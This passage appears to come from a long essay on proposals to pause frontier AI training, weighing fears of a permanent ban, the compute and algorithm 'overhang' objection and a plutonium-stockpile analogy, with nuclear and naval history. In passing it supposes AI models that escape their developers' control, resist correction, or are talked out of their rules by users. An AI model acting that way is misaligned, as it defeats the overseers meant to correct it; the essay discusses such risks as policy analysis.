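Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, had the opposite worry, that a pause might last too long. He thought there was a 10 to 50 percent chance that governments would hold back the spread of advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. He argued that if campaigners won even a short pause, it could easily turn into a ban of this kind.

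He divided past moratoria into two groups. Scientists and officials soon lifted some, such as the pause on recombinant DNA research that began in 1974. Others became lasting bans. He listed human cloning and the nuclear test moratorium of 1958, which he said later became law in the treaty of 1963. He also cited Germany's nuclear power stations. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the government ordered a three-month moratorium, which became part of a plan to close every reactor in the country.

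Barnett expected AI to follow the second pattern because nobody knows how to prove that a new system is safe. He doubted that developers could supply such proof in six months, or perhaps even in decades, if governments demanded it. This is a serious objection because the letter's standard is safety "beyond a reasonable doubt." He thought a decades-long ban would probably require something like a world government with intrusive surveillance powers, because computing gets cheaper and any country that broke the ban could become immensely rich.

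The 1958 moratorium is a poor example for his purposes. It covered both underground and atmospheric tests, but it collapsed, and more than 200 tests followed before the governments agreed to the 1963 treaty, a narrower ban that let them continue testing underground. Anyone planning a pause in 1958 should have worried more that a rival would secretly prepare to resume testing than that the pause would become permanent.

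His German example is better, but the moratorium returned the country to a policy that many voters already supported. Germany had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and the government had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before Fukushima.

The American moratorium on nuclear tests would have been a stronger nuclear example for Barnett, but he did not use it. Congress imposed it for nine months in 1992. President Clinton extended it the following year, and it was still in place three decades later, although the Senate had refused to ratify a treaty banning all tests. Britain's moratorium on making fissile material for weapons has also lasted since 1995, when the government described it as a step pending an international ban.

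Those two pauses lasted because the governments had little need to resume. The United States had carried out more than a thousand tests and could maintain its weapons without more, and Britain had enough plutonium. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, it was behind and its generals wanted new weapons. AI companies today are more like the Soviet generals than the governments of the 1990s, because each company expects to gain from its next model. That makes an accidental permanent ban less likely than Barnett feared, unless voters come to dislike AI as much as many Germans disliked nuclear power.

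## The overhang objection to a pause

Matthew Barnett feared that a pause would never end, while other critics have worried that AI would advance abruptly after one. While developers waited, chipmakers would keep making better chips and researchers would keep finding better methods. Once the pause ended, developers could use all these improvements at once, and AI might advance as far in a few months as it otherwise would have in years.

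People who study AI risk call this stored-up potential an overhang. A hardware overhang is unused computing power that developers could put into larger training runs. An algorithmic overhang consists of better training methods that nobody has yet applied at full scale. Before the letter was published, McAleese (2022) asked in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* whether delaying superhuman AI would make humanity safer, and named a hardware overhang as something that could increase the danger.

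### The argument in steps

The full objection has five steps:

1. Chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause.
2. The pause ends.
3. Developers put the accumulated improvements into new models at once.
4. The models' abilities jump instead of rising gradually.
5. A jump is more dangerous than the same rise spread over several years.

The usual reason given for the last step is that if AI jumps from one level to a much higher one, safety researchers have little time to study the models in between, and the public has little time to get used to them.

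*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a LessWrong post drafted in August 2023, argues that people who raise this objection often leave their conclusion unclear. Some make only the weak claim that a pause gains less time than it lasts, while others make the strong claim that it does net harm.

Suppose AI will become dangerous after four more years of progress at the normal rate, and governments impose a two-year pause today.

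| What happens | Years until AI becomes dangerous | Years spent with models better than today's |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 4 | 4 |
| Progress resumes at the normal rate | 6 | 4 |
| Progress resumes at 1.5 times the normal rate | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| AI returns to its old trend within a year | 4 | 2 |

The weak claim is true in the last two rows. In the final row the pause gains no time, because AI becomes dangerous in the same year as it would have without the pause. Even there, the strong claim holds only if researchers learn more from newer models than from today's, because the pause gives them two more years with today's models and two fewer with newer ones.

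The example also depends on when AI would have become dangerous without a pause. If that were one year away instead of four, a two-year pause would postpone it to about two years and four months from now, even if progress fully returned to trend a year after the pause. The LessWrong post makes the general point that a pause is most useful if AI would otherwise have become dangerous before the pause ended.

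The post argues that anyone who claims a side effect of delay outweighs the delay itself should have to prove it. It also argues that people who expect to learn most from nearly superhuman models usually expect the final stretch of progress to be short, perhaps a couple of years. Developers would then have to use up the overhang within months for researchers to lose much time. According to the post, they probably could not, since some of the work has to happen in sequence. This is plausible for a long pause, after which companies would have to rebuild teams and equipment, but less so for a short one.

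### How much would build up

By a rough calculation, six months of progress in chips and algorithms would let a company with an unchanged budget train a model as if it had about twice the compute. This assumes that chip price-performance, the amount of computing a dollar buys, improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, and that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of 3 a year. Over six months, these rates give factors of about 1.18 and 1.73, which multiply to about 2. That is small compared with the estimated seventyfold increase in compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

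Over five years, the same rates give factors of 5.4 and 243, which multiply to about 1,300. Because growth compounds, a pause ten times as long creates an overhang several hundred times as large.

A pause would probably slow research on algorithms too. If a year's progress took two years, the five-year total would fall from 1,300 to about 84.

More recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated 5 November 2026) estimates that chip price-performance improves by a factor of 1.49 a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of 10 times a year for improvements in software, including training data as well as algorithms, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

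| Yearly improvement | After six months | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips 1.4, algorithms 3 | 2.0 | 1,300 |
| The same, with algorithmic progress at half pace | 1.6 | 84 |
| Chips 1.49, software 10 | 3.9 | 730,000 |
| The same, with software progress at half pace | 2.2 | 2,300 |
| Chips 1.49, software 2 | 1.7 | 235 |
| Chips 1.49, software 50 | 8.6 | 2.3 billion |

The factor for a six-month pause is in single digits in every row, but for a five-year pause it ranges from 84 to 2.3 billion. That range is too wide to estimate how large the overhang from a long pause would be.

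These factors should also be compared with growth without a pause. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, mostly because companies spend more. Combined with a tenfold yearly improvement in software, that makes 50 times a year, or about 7 times in six months. A developer that resumed after six months with its old budget would jump by a factor of 3.9, less than the 7 it would have reached without a pause. If it had saved money for a larger run, it could make up most of the difference.

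A commenter under the LessWrong post estimated that a three-year pause would end with a roughly 32,000-fold jump, from a factor of 64 for three new generations of chips, another 64 for algorithms and 8 for growing budgets. Epoch AI's rates give 3.3 for chips and 1,000 for software, or about 26,000 in total with the same allowance for budgets. The totals are close only because the commenter's large overestimate for chips roughly cancels a large underestimate for algorithms. Three years without a pause would give a larger increase, about 125,000-fold, so the objection is about how suddenly progress would arrive rather than the total amount.

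### Why the rates are uncertain

Estimates of software progress differ partly because researchers measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of roughly 3 to 4 times a year. One comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covered only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The newer best guess of 10 times a year also includes the training that follows.

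*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of achieving a given score on standard tests had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Part of that fall came from cheaper chips and competition between companies, and the paper's estimate for algorithms alone was a factor of about 3 a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher figure, but it measures the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing level of ability. Matching a known result is probably easier than reaching a new level, so 60 is likely too high a rate for estimating the overhang at the frontier.

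Some software progress might also stop during a pause. In distillation, for example, developers train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can save most of the compute. If nobody may train stronger models, developers will have no better models to distill from.

Other methods save more compute the larger the training run. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, a newer model design needed about 6 times less compute than an older one in a small run, and 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. A limit on large runs would make such methods harder to discover. But it would also delay the full benefit of methods that researchers already knew, which developers would get as soon as they could train larger models.

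AI may now be speeding up progress by helping to build its successors, if Amodei is right. During a halt to training in 2023, human researchers would have had to find better algorithms themselves. Existing models could now do much of that work during a pause, unless its terms forbade it.

According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, price-performance improved only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as companies bought a new generation of Nvidia chips. At the earlier rate, a dollar would have bought about 3 percent more computing power by the end of the letter's proposed six-month pause. But quarterly spending on AI chips rose from about $3.8 billion to $15.5 billion during 2023. If those purchases had gone ahead during a pause, most of the hardware overhang would have come from the number of new chips, which a calculation based on price-performance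 leaves out.

### Searching for overhang in other technologies

Developers might not do what arithmetic shows they could do after a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for precedents and answered "No".

The search for overhang covered two collections of data, one with 135 entries, mostly on the cost and production of technologies, and one with 21 case studies of possible sudden progress. Together they contained several hundred graphs, which were checked for steady growth, a pause, and then rapid growth back to the old trend. A case counted as overhang only if the pause had an outside cause, such as a war or a law, and the recovery came from better inputs.

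The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and, apart from a new record in 1947, did not properly resume until 1963. During that time, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Once private buyers could get them, someone put one in a car, and the record rose extremely fast for two years. It still did not quite reach the old trend, and another pause followed. Few people were trying to break the record, and the most expensive cars cost only tens of millions of dollars. In a better-funded field, somebody would probably have tried a jet engine sooner.

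Optical cables also showed a pause followed by a recovery, but the cause was technical, because the next design needed three improvements at once. Alcohol under American Prohibition seemed a promising case, since brewing and distilling continued abroad while general industry improved at home. The author found no good data on costs, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in price.

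AI Impacts offered three explanations. Temporary bans tend to become lasting or leave stricter rules in place. They also discourage investors and students, who may not come back. And if the banned technology accounts for much of the demand for its inputs, those inputs improve more slowly during the ban. Jet engines, by contrast, kept improving because they were being developed for uses other than record-breaking cars.

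The author also pointed to nuclear power. Reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules helped reverse the trend. Supporters of nuclear power say looser rules could cut costs by a factor of ten, back to the level of the 1960s, but none predicts the million-fold fall that would put costs back on the old trend. A reader replied that nuclear power does have an overhang, because engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built. The reader still expected growth to be slow at first, since the industry would have to train workers and rebuild factories.

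The search is useful evidence against assuming that technologies always rebound, but weaker evidence about what would happen after an AI pause, because AI Impacts did not report how many of the technologies had gone through an imposed pause that later ended. If only a few had, one partial example among them would be stronger evidence of a rebound than one among several hundred graphs. The burst of nuclear tests after the 1958 moratorium collapsed might be another example.

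### The interwar navies

A reader proposed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a stronger example. The treaty sharply restricted the building of battleships until its limits lapsed at the end of 1936, and aircraft improved greatly during that time. The United States then built 10 battleships and 141 aircraft carriers for the Second World War, and by one set of figures its navy grew from about 2 million tons in 1940 to more than 11 million in 1945. The reader argued that Japan had been preparing to fight a much smaller fleet.

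The AI Impacts study examined naval tonnage figures for many countries from 1865 to 2011. The figures seemed to show an overhang for the American navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. A naval history blogger then persuaded its author that the figures were unreliable. They mixed warships with supply ships, and active ships with those in reserve. In places they seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten, and no better data set existed.

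Better data might not help much, because the United States was at war and would have built many ships after 1941 with or without an earlier treaty. A navy's size depends mainly on how much a government chooses to spend. Aircraft are a more relevant example. They improved while countries were building few ships, and the new carriers could use the better planes immediately. An overhang is supposed to work this way, but the war makes it impossible to tell how much of the growth came from an overhang.

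### Is AI different?

Another reader thought the comparison with cars and ships missed the point, because AI depends on compute far more directly. Researchers had repeatedly set new records soon after getting better hardware, by trying methods that older machines could not run. In 2012, for instance, a University of Toronto team used two video-game graphics cards to train a kind of neural network that dated from the 1980s, and won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

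This is an example of stored-up hardware producing a jump. But no government had imposed a pause, and AI researchers were then such minor customers that chipmakers would have developed the cards without them. In that respect the cards were like jet engines. AI developers are now among the main buyers of advanced chips, so stopping their work would affect chip development much more. The 2012 result supports the claim that developers would use an overhang quickly, but it provides little evidence of how large one would become.

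### Belrose's case against a pause

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, wrote the 2023 essay that likened the years before GPT-3 to a pause. Belrose feared that a pause would worsen alignment research, shift work to less careful countries, and lead to a sudden jump in AI ability. Belrose thought nearly all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI came from such jumps.

The reasoning is that engineers make things safe by trying something, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. If each AI system is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can repeat this many times, and use systems they have already tested to help check new ones. After a large jump, they might face a system too capable to correct. Belrose expected progress to be gradual by default, because each further gain in ability takes a much larger increase in compute.

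Belrose then argued that any pause governments were likely to adopt would leave out hardware, since chips have so many other uses. Existing models would become more useful as computing got cheaper, because they could try out many answers and compare them. Belrose assumed that price-performance would double every two and a half years, increasing 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty.

Those numbers are less alarming when compared with the recent growth of frontier training compute, which has increased 16-fold about every 21 months. On Belrose's figures, better chips would add less than two years' worth of that growth during a ten-year halt. A large overhang would also require better algorithms, bigger budgets or a growing stock of chips.

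The expectation of gradual progress has also become harder to defend. The overhang objection compares a jump after a pause with a steady rise without one. If AI is speeding up its own development, as Amodei believes, progress may not be steady even without a pause. Someone who fears jumps as much as Belrose did would then have a reason to slow the use of AI in AI research, even if they opposed a general pause.

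### When a faster rise is more dangerous

Even if a pause does lead to a jump in ability, that does not settle whether the pause does harm. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates two kinds of danger. State hazard comes from having a model of a given ability in use, and it accumulates each month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and accumulates with each gain in ability.

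A small formula shows why speed may or may not matter. Suppose the monthly risk from advancing is proportional to vᵃ, where v is the speed of progress. Covering a distance D takes D/v months, so the total risk is proportional to

D × vᵃ⁻¹

If a is 1, speed cancels out, and a sudden rise is as risky as a slow one. If a is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk.

Gan's model sets a at 1. In its main scenario, AI takes 18 months at full speed to get from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything. Available compute doubles every six months, which makes research twice as fast after a year. If the developer pauses for the first 12 months and then resumes with the compute that has accumulated, Gan's formulas imply that it finishes about 23 months from the start. The year's pause therefore delays the finish by only about five months, as the weak claim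 predicts.

Yet the pause makes people safer in this scenario, even if safety researchers learn nothing from it. The chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points from 75 percent, because the developer moves through the more dangerous levels faster. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises that chance, because people then spend the pause living with a more dangerous model. The 75 percent is a judgement from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the direction of these results matters more than their size.

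As Gan points out, faster progress after a pause could add risk if step hazard rises more than in proportion to speed, that is, if a is above 1. The strong claim depends on this condition. Nobody has measured a, but there are reasons to think it is above 1. When models follow each other quickly, developers have less time to test each one, and people have less time to prepare. But if most of the danger lies in crossing one threshold, such as the first model able to escape its developers' control, how fast developers approach it may matter less than how much they know when they reach it.

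### Bostrom on when to pause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom treats overhang as one danger among many. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks when people should launch an AI far more capable than humans if only the interests of those now alive count. He compares the decision to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. People now have about 40 years left on average, and he supposes that successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 by ending ageing. Launching at once would then raise life expectancy unless it had more than about a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. Anyone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent would accept far less risk.

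Delay can still be worthwhile if safety improves in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic model, the risk at launch starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r. The yearly death rate is m₀ before superintelligence and m₁ after it. The best waiting time is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, a starting risk of 20 percent justifies waiting about eight months, and a starting risk of 50 percent justifies more than nine years.

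Bostrom leaves overhang out of these models but includes it in a list of ways a pause could backfire. He warns that continued progress in hardware and algorithms during a pause could lead to "explosive advances" once it ends, and people would have missed the chance to adapt to weaker systems. In a more extreme case, the pause would last until anyone could run a dangerous model on an ordinary computer, and nobody could control it any longer.

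In his model, safety work that cuts the risk by 10 percent a year cuts it by about 41 percent over five years. An overhang would cancel that benefit if it made the eventual launch about 1.7 times as dangerous. If safety work cut the risk by 20 percent a year, the overhang would have to make the launch about three times as dangerous. The strong claim therefore depends on how productive safety research is during the pause, as well as on what happens afterwards.

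Bostrom favours moving quickly until the technology for superintelligence exists, then pausing briefly before using it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers could then study the actual system instead of weaker predecessors, and he expects them to make their fastest progress in the first weeks and months. A short pause also leaves less time for an overhang to build up. But if researchers learned nothing during a late pause, it would only prolong exposure to a dangerous system, as it does in Gan's model.

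A critic of the paper replied that a pause would have failed if it allowed chips and algorithms to improve. In the critic's view, a proper pause would stop both kinds of progress, and governments would not lift it until there was agreement that AI was safe. This reply answers the objection by assuming a much stricter policy than the 2023 letter requested, whereas Belrose argued that campaigners should judge the pause they are likely to get.

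### Ways to reduce an overhang

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues mainly that a pause would reduce demand. If developers could not train larger models, they would order fewer chips, fund less research and hire fewer people, so all these inputs would grow more slowly. The post treats the 2023 chip shortage as evidence, since manufacturers that were cautious about expanding during a boom would probably be more cautious during a pause.

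Commenters disagreed, arguing that the shortage might have reflected physical limits on building factories, or Nvidia's ability to profit from scarce supply. They also expected people to keep buying chips to run existing models. The letter let companies go on selling their products, so this is a serious problem for applying the argument to the pause it proposed. Six months is also too short for lower demand to have much effect. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centres take about two years to build, so companies would go on opening sites they had begun long before the pause. Falling demand is a better answer to the overhang objection for a five-year pause that people expect to last.

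Governments could also extend a pause to hardware. One commenter preferred delaying chip factories to restricting training, because nobody can quickly make up for a factory that opens five years late. Delaying factories would address the hardware overhang directly, much as closing reactors stops a stock of plutonium from growing. The bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would do part of this by halting new AI computing power in the United States, but it would not bind other countries. A hardware pause would also burden people who use chips for other things, and it would not stop algorithms from improving.

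Lifting the pause in stages would spread out the jump. Regulators could let the largest permitted training run double every six months, or grow fourfold a year, which is slower than the recent growth of fivefold a year. Belrose accepted that a gradual end would help but doubted that governments would manage one, because countries outside the pause would be catching up and companies and voters would press for a quick end. Belrose also expected that, even with a careful schedule, the hardware legally available for training would improve faster than it would have without a pause.

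Algorithms are harder to release in stages, and how much unused improvement builds up depends on what the pause restricts. If it limits compute, developers can use each better algorithm immediately in models below the limit, so AI keeps improving and less builds up. If it limits ability, as the letter's phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" suggests, developers have to hold back any improvement that would take a model past the limit, and more builds up. A pause that does more to stop models from improving therefore risks a larger jump afterwards, unless it also slows research.

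One commenter noted that weaker companies could also use a pause to learn what the leaders already know, so more companies would be level when work resumed. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, extra competitors usually make everyone take more risks. A pause could therefore lead to more risk-taking even if chips did not improve.

Growing compute can also make a mutual pause harder to maintain. In the main example in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up secretly with a rival that had stopped. Two years into a pause in which compute kept growing, it would need fewer than six. The rival would then have about half as long to notice and respond. Slowing compute growth would therefore help protect the agreement while it lasted, as well as reduce the jump when it ended.

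## The plutonium overhang

The overhang objection has a nuclear equivalent. A government that stops assembling weapons but keeps its reactors running will accumulate plutonium, so it can build weapons faster than before when it resumes. Critics of the letter can use this to argue that a pause in training postpones a danger and then brings it on all at once. The letter's defenders can respond that nobody would build more bombs to keep plutonium from piling up, so there is no reason to build more powerful AI to keep chips from piling up.

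### Forty kilograms a month

A hypothetical country's reactors produce 40 kilograms of plutonium a month. It starts with 100 weapons and its workshops could assemble ten more a month, but at 8 kilograms per weapon it has only enough plutonium to build five. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, uses 8 kilograms as its accounting unit because it cannot rule out that a government with that much could make a bomb. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms, but the agency's unit allows for losses in manufacture.

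| What the government does for six months | Weapons after 6 months | Weapons after 12 months | Plutonium in store after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 130 | 160 | None |
| Stops assembly but runs the reactors | 100 | 160 | 240 kg |
| Stops the reactors, with nothing in store | 100 | 130 | None |
| Stops the reactors, with 240 kg already in store | 130 | 160 | None |

If weapons assembly stops for six months while the reactors keep running, 240 kilograms of plutonium accumulates, enough for 30 weapons. When assembly resumes, the workshops build ten weapons a month, half from the stored plutonium and half from new production, and six months later the arsenal is as large as it would have been without the pause. If the reactors stop instead, the workshops have no plutonium to work with, and the arsenal stays 30 weapons behind.

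But a country that already has 240 kilograms of plutonium in storage can keep assembling weapons throughout the shutdown. It uses up its reserve, but its arsenal grows as fast as it would have with the reactors running. Stopping the reactors therefore limits the arsenal only once the reserve is gone or the country is barred from using it.

Catching up also requires spare assembly capacity. If the workshops could assemble only six weapons a month, the country would need two and a half years to catch up, and at five a month it would never catch up.

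The United States has a large stockpile of plutonium but is slow to make it into pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. *Pitting Nuclear Modernization Against Powering AI*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, puts the country's plutonium beyond defence needs at more than 60 tonnes in 2012, when the government last reported it. Congress has ordered the government to make 80 pits a year by 2030, a plan that government auditors found unrealistic. Even at that rate, 60 tonnes would last more than ninety years if each pit used 8 kilograms. The country could rearm faster than this suggests, because it also keeps thousands of old pits from dismantled weapons.

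### The letter in nuclear terms

This comparison likens chip factories to reactors, chips to plutonium, and training runs to weapons assembly. The letter asked laboratories to pause training runs but did not call for a halt to chip production.

Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 chips, gains 1,000 a month and uses all of them for each training run. If it pauses training for six months but keeps receiving chips, it will have 16,000 at the end, and its next run will be as large as it would have been without the pause. If deliveries stop too, it will still have 10,000 chips and will stay 6,000 behind where it would have been.

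After a pause, the laboratory catches up at once, while the bomb-maker needs six months. Weapons accumulate, but a new model mostly replaces the last one, so the laboratory doesn't have to train the models it skipped, although it misses what it would have learned from them. The comparison is also inexact because chips can do other work during a pause and go out of date, while stored plutonium does neither.

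In *on the fli open letter*, Zvi supported the letter but expected it to have very little effect on the pace of progress. During a pause, OpenAI could use the computers meant for GPT-5 to run GPT-4, and afterward train a model that was almost six months better, "GPT-5.2 or what not". Zvi valued the pause as practice in cooperating, and thought an overhang would become a real concern only if a pause lasted much longer.

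*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) instead compares training to enriching uranium and chips to centrifuges. Even in this comparison, the growing number of chips is still a problem, because it largely determines how big the next training run can be.

### Building bombs to use up the plutonium

A hypothetical official in 1950 worries that someone might one day rush to turn the whole growing store of plutonium into bombs, and so recommends turning it into bombs now, as fast as it arrives. Nobody would accept this advice, because it would guarantee that the plutonium became bombs, which is otherwise only a possibility, and because the government could shut the reactors or lock up the plutonium instead.

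People have seriously made the equivalent argument about AI. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes the argument and rejects it. Proponents reason that if the smartest AI systems always need most of the world's computing hardware, no single breakthrough can suddenly produce thousands of them, and people have time to adapt. They conclude that developers should advance quickly, before too much hardware exists.

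Sam Altman gave this as a reason for moving fast in 2023, and then rushed to build far more hardware. That is like wanting to use up plutonium promptly and then ordering more reactors. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the argument an excuse. Altman's inconsistency doesn't make it false, but it reveals a practical weakness. Successful models attract customers and investors, whose money buys more chips, whereas a government that turned all its plutonium into bombs would empty its store.

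Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that using all the hardware would prevent jumps in capability. Training a model can take far more computing than running it, so when a training run ends, its chips can run a large number of copies. This creates an overhang without any pause. Unlike a bomb, an AI might also help design its successors. Even if it needed much of the world's hardware at first, it might find better algorithms and chip designs, so that thousands of such systems could soon run.

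### What the harm depends on

The official's advice is absurd because the harm from bombs grows roughly with the number held. A thief could steal any one of them, a crew could drop it, or a government could use it. A country with 130 weapons is more dangerous than the same country with 100, however quickly it built them, so even a pause in assembly that the country later makes up for completely does some good. Over the twelve months in the example, the country has 115 weapons on average instead of 130.

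In the overhang objection, harm depends on how sudden the growth is, since a jump leaves people less time to learn from each step. Suppose the danger in each month were proportional to the square of the number of weapons added. Without a pause, the country adds five weapons a month for twelve months, for a total danger of 12 × 25 = 300. With a pause in assembly, it adds none for six months and then ten a month for six, for a total of 6 × 100 = 600. The pause therefore doubles the danger from sudden growth, although it lowers the average arsenal by 15 weapons.

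Speed matters a little even with bombs, since a rival that sees the rate of assembly double may fear an attack. But building one more bomb of a familiar design teaches its makers almost nothing. A new frontier model may have abilities that nobody has seen before, so it is more like a new kind of weapon, such as the hydrogen bomb. The first full-scale hydrogen bomb test, in 1952, was roughly 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

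Someone can consistently reject the official's advice and still want AI to advance gradually. The bomb comparison refutes only the crude argument that using up an input is good in itself. Anyone making the better argument has to show that people would learn enough from the intermediate models to make up for having dangerous ones sooner.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* describes some of the assumptions behind the overhang argument. Suppose AI ability can rise from 0 to 10 either by one point per period or all at once after nine periods at zero. Preferring the steady rise assumes that the danger starts at 10. If it starts at 2, the steady rise reaches it in the second period, long before the pause would have ended. A policy of learning from each step therefore requires some idea of which step is the last safe one, and the lessons must still hold once the models become dangerous.

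Yudkowsky and Soares think that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, and that nobody is close to knowing how to grow one that reliably cares about what its makers intend. In their view, growing more systems sooner would not solve that. They are probably too dismissive of what smaller steps can teach. For instance, developers have learned from each generation of chatbots how users talk chatbots out of their rules. It is much less clear whether such lessons would apply to a system that can resist correction.

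The United States learned how to make nuclear weapons safer from the weapons it already had. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. After the second crash, the Air Force stopped routinely flying armed bombers on alert, and designers later adopted explosives that are much harder to set off by accident. A larger arsenal would not have made these lessons any clearer. AI researchers could likewise learn from existing models during a pause.

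AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that an overhang matters only if the limit on training ends suddenly or somebody evades it. What laboratories could do without the limit makes no difference while the limit is stable, as the limit on Japan's plutonium has been for decades. But a large store makes a limit less stable, because it shortens the breakout time. In the example, a government that broke its promise not to assemble weapons could have 30 more in three months if it had 240 kilograms of plutonium in store, but would need at least six months with only the output of its reactors.

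### The quarrel over existing stocks

Diplomats have argued about this problem for more than thirty years. In 1993 the United Nations General Assembly called for a treaty banning the production of fissile material for weapons, known as the fissile material cut-off treaty. Negotiations were to take place at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where decisions require every member's agreement. Governments could not agree on whether the treaty should also cover the material they already had. In 1995 the Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon got them to accept a mandate that left the question open, so that any delegation could raise it during the talks.

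The talks have barely begun. Pakistan has blocked them since 2009, arguing that a ban on new production alone would lock in India's larger stock. If one country has enough spare material for 500 weapons and its neighbour has enough for 50, a treaty that stops production in both would make that imbalance permanent. Pakistan is right about the imbalance, though it also has a selfish reason to object, since it can keep making plutonium while the dispute continues.

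The United States, Russia, Britain and France want a treaty that covers only future production. They stopped making material for weapons long ago, so it would require little change from them. But their position also has practical grounds, since a production ban would at least stop the total from growing, and old stocks are difficult to check. When the American government published an account of its plutonium in 1996, the records and the measured inventory differed by 2.8 tonnes. The government attributed most of the difference to measurement and accounting problems, but 2.8 tonnes is enough for 350 weapons at 8 kilograms per weapon.

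The International Panel on Fissile Materials proposed a compromise in 2009. Countries would be allowed to keep the material in their weapons programmes, but they could not use civilian plutonium, or material they had declared surplus, in weapons. This would leave India's advantage in place while preventing the largest surpluses from becoming warheads again.

A freeze on AI chips would probably cause a similar dispute. The United States has far more advanced chips than China, so a ban on making new ones would preserve the American lead, and China could object as Pakistan has. If the agreement stopped only training, China could use the time to build up its stock of chips, and the United States would object instead. Negotiators would have to settle how many chips each side may keep as well as how many it may make.

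### Getting rid of plutonium

Russia and the United States have eliminated a large stock of weapons material once, though it was uranium rather than plutonium. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia took 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons programme and diluted it with uranium containing much less uranium-235, so that it could be used as reactor fuel but not in a bomb. By 2013 Russia had shipped all of it to the United States, where it produced about a tenth of the country's electricity for much of that time. At the agency's figure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per weapon, the material would have been enough for roughly 20,000 weapons.

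The uranium deal worked because Russia needed the money, American power companies needed the fuel, and the weapons uranium was simple to dilute but would have been slow to enrich again. Plutonium has no harmless natural form to dilute it with. Chemists can separate it from most materials that engineers mix it with, and fuel made from it costs more than ordinary uranium fuel.

In 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium, enough for 4,250 weapons at 8 kilograms each. The United States planned to turn its share into mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium, at a plant at Savannah River, South Carolina. According to CSIS, the plan proved too expensive, and the government also wanted the money to modernise its nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy chose instead to dilute the plutonium with other material and bury it in New Mexico,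 at an estimated cost of $20 billion.

President Vladimir Putin objected that the Americans could dig up buried plutonium and make it usable in weapons again. Spent reactor fuel is much less attractive to a bomb-maker because it is intensely radioactive and contains more of the isotopes that weapon designers try to avoid. In October 2016 Putin suspended the agreement, citing hostile American actions, and set conditions for resuming it that included an end to sanctions. His technical complaint was reasonable, but those conditions had nothing to do with plutonium. Russia formally withdrew in October 2025.

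In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to halt the burial programme and offer surplus plutonium to companies as fuel for advanced reactors, partly to supply electricity to AI data centres. The plan covers about 20 tonnes, enough for 2,500 weapons. Democrats in Congress warned that the plan would make theft easier and help spread the technology for extracting plutonium. They estimated that processing would cost up to $49 billion.

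Senator Ed Markey also complained that the plan would give away plutonium that "could otherwise help to maintain the nuclear arsenal". CSIS finds this odd, because Markey has long opposed modernising American nuclear weapons. His objection shows that as long as "surplus" plutonium exists in usable form, officials can go back to counting it as a reserve for weapons, even after promising to destroy it.

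Using the plutonium in reactors would answer Putin's technical objection better than burial did, but workers would first have to move tonnes of it through factories and laboratories. CSIS is more concerned that the fuel programme would compete with weapons work for the few sites and trained workers able to handle plutonium. A quarter-century after the agreement, most of the 68 tonnes still exists.

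### Limits on the input and the stock

A durable limit on nuclear weapons must cover both the reactors and the plutonium already in store. A pause in assembly alone lets a reserve of plutonium build up, and a country that only shuts down its reactors can continue to build weapons from its existing stock. The 1964 cuts slowed plutonium production but left enormous stocks untouched. The 2023 letter proposed no rule for the production of AI chips or for the chips that already existed.

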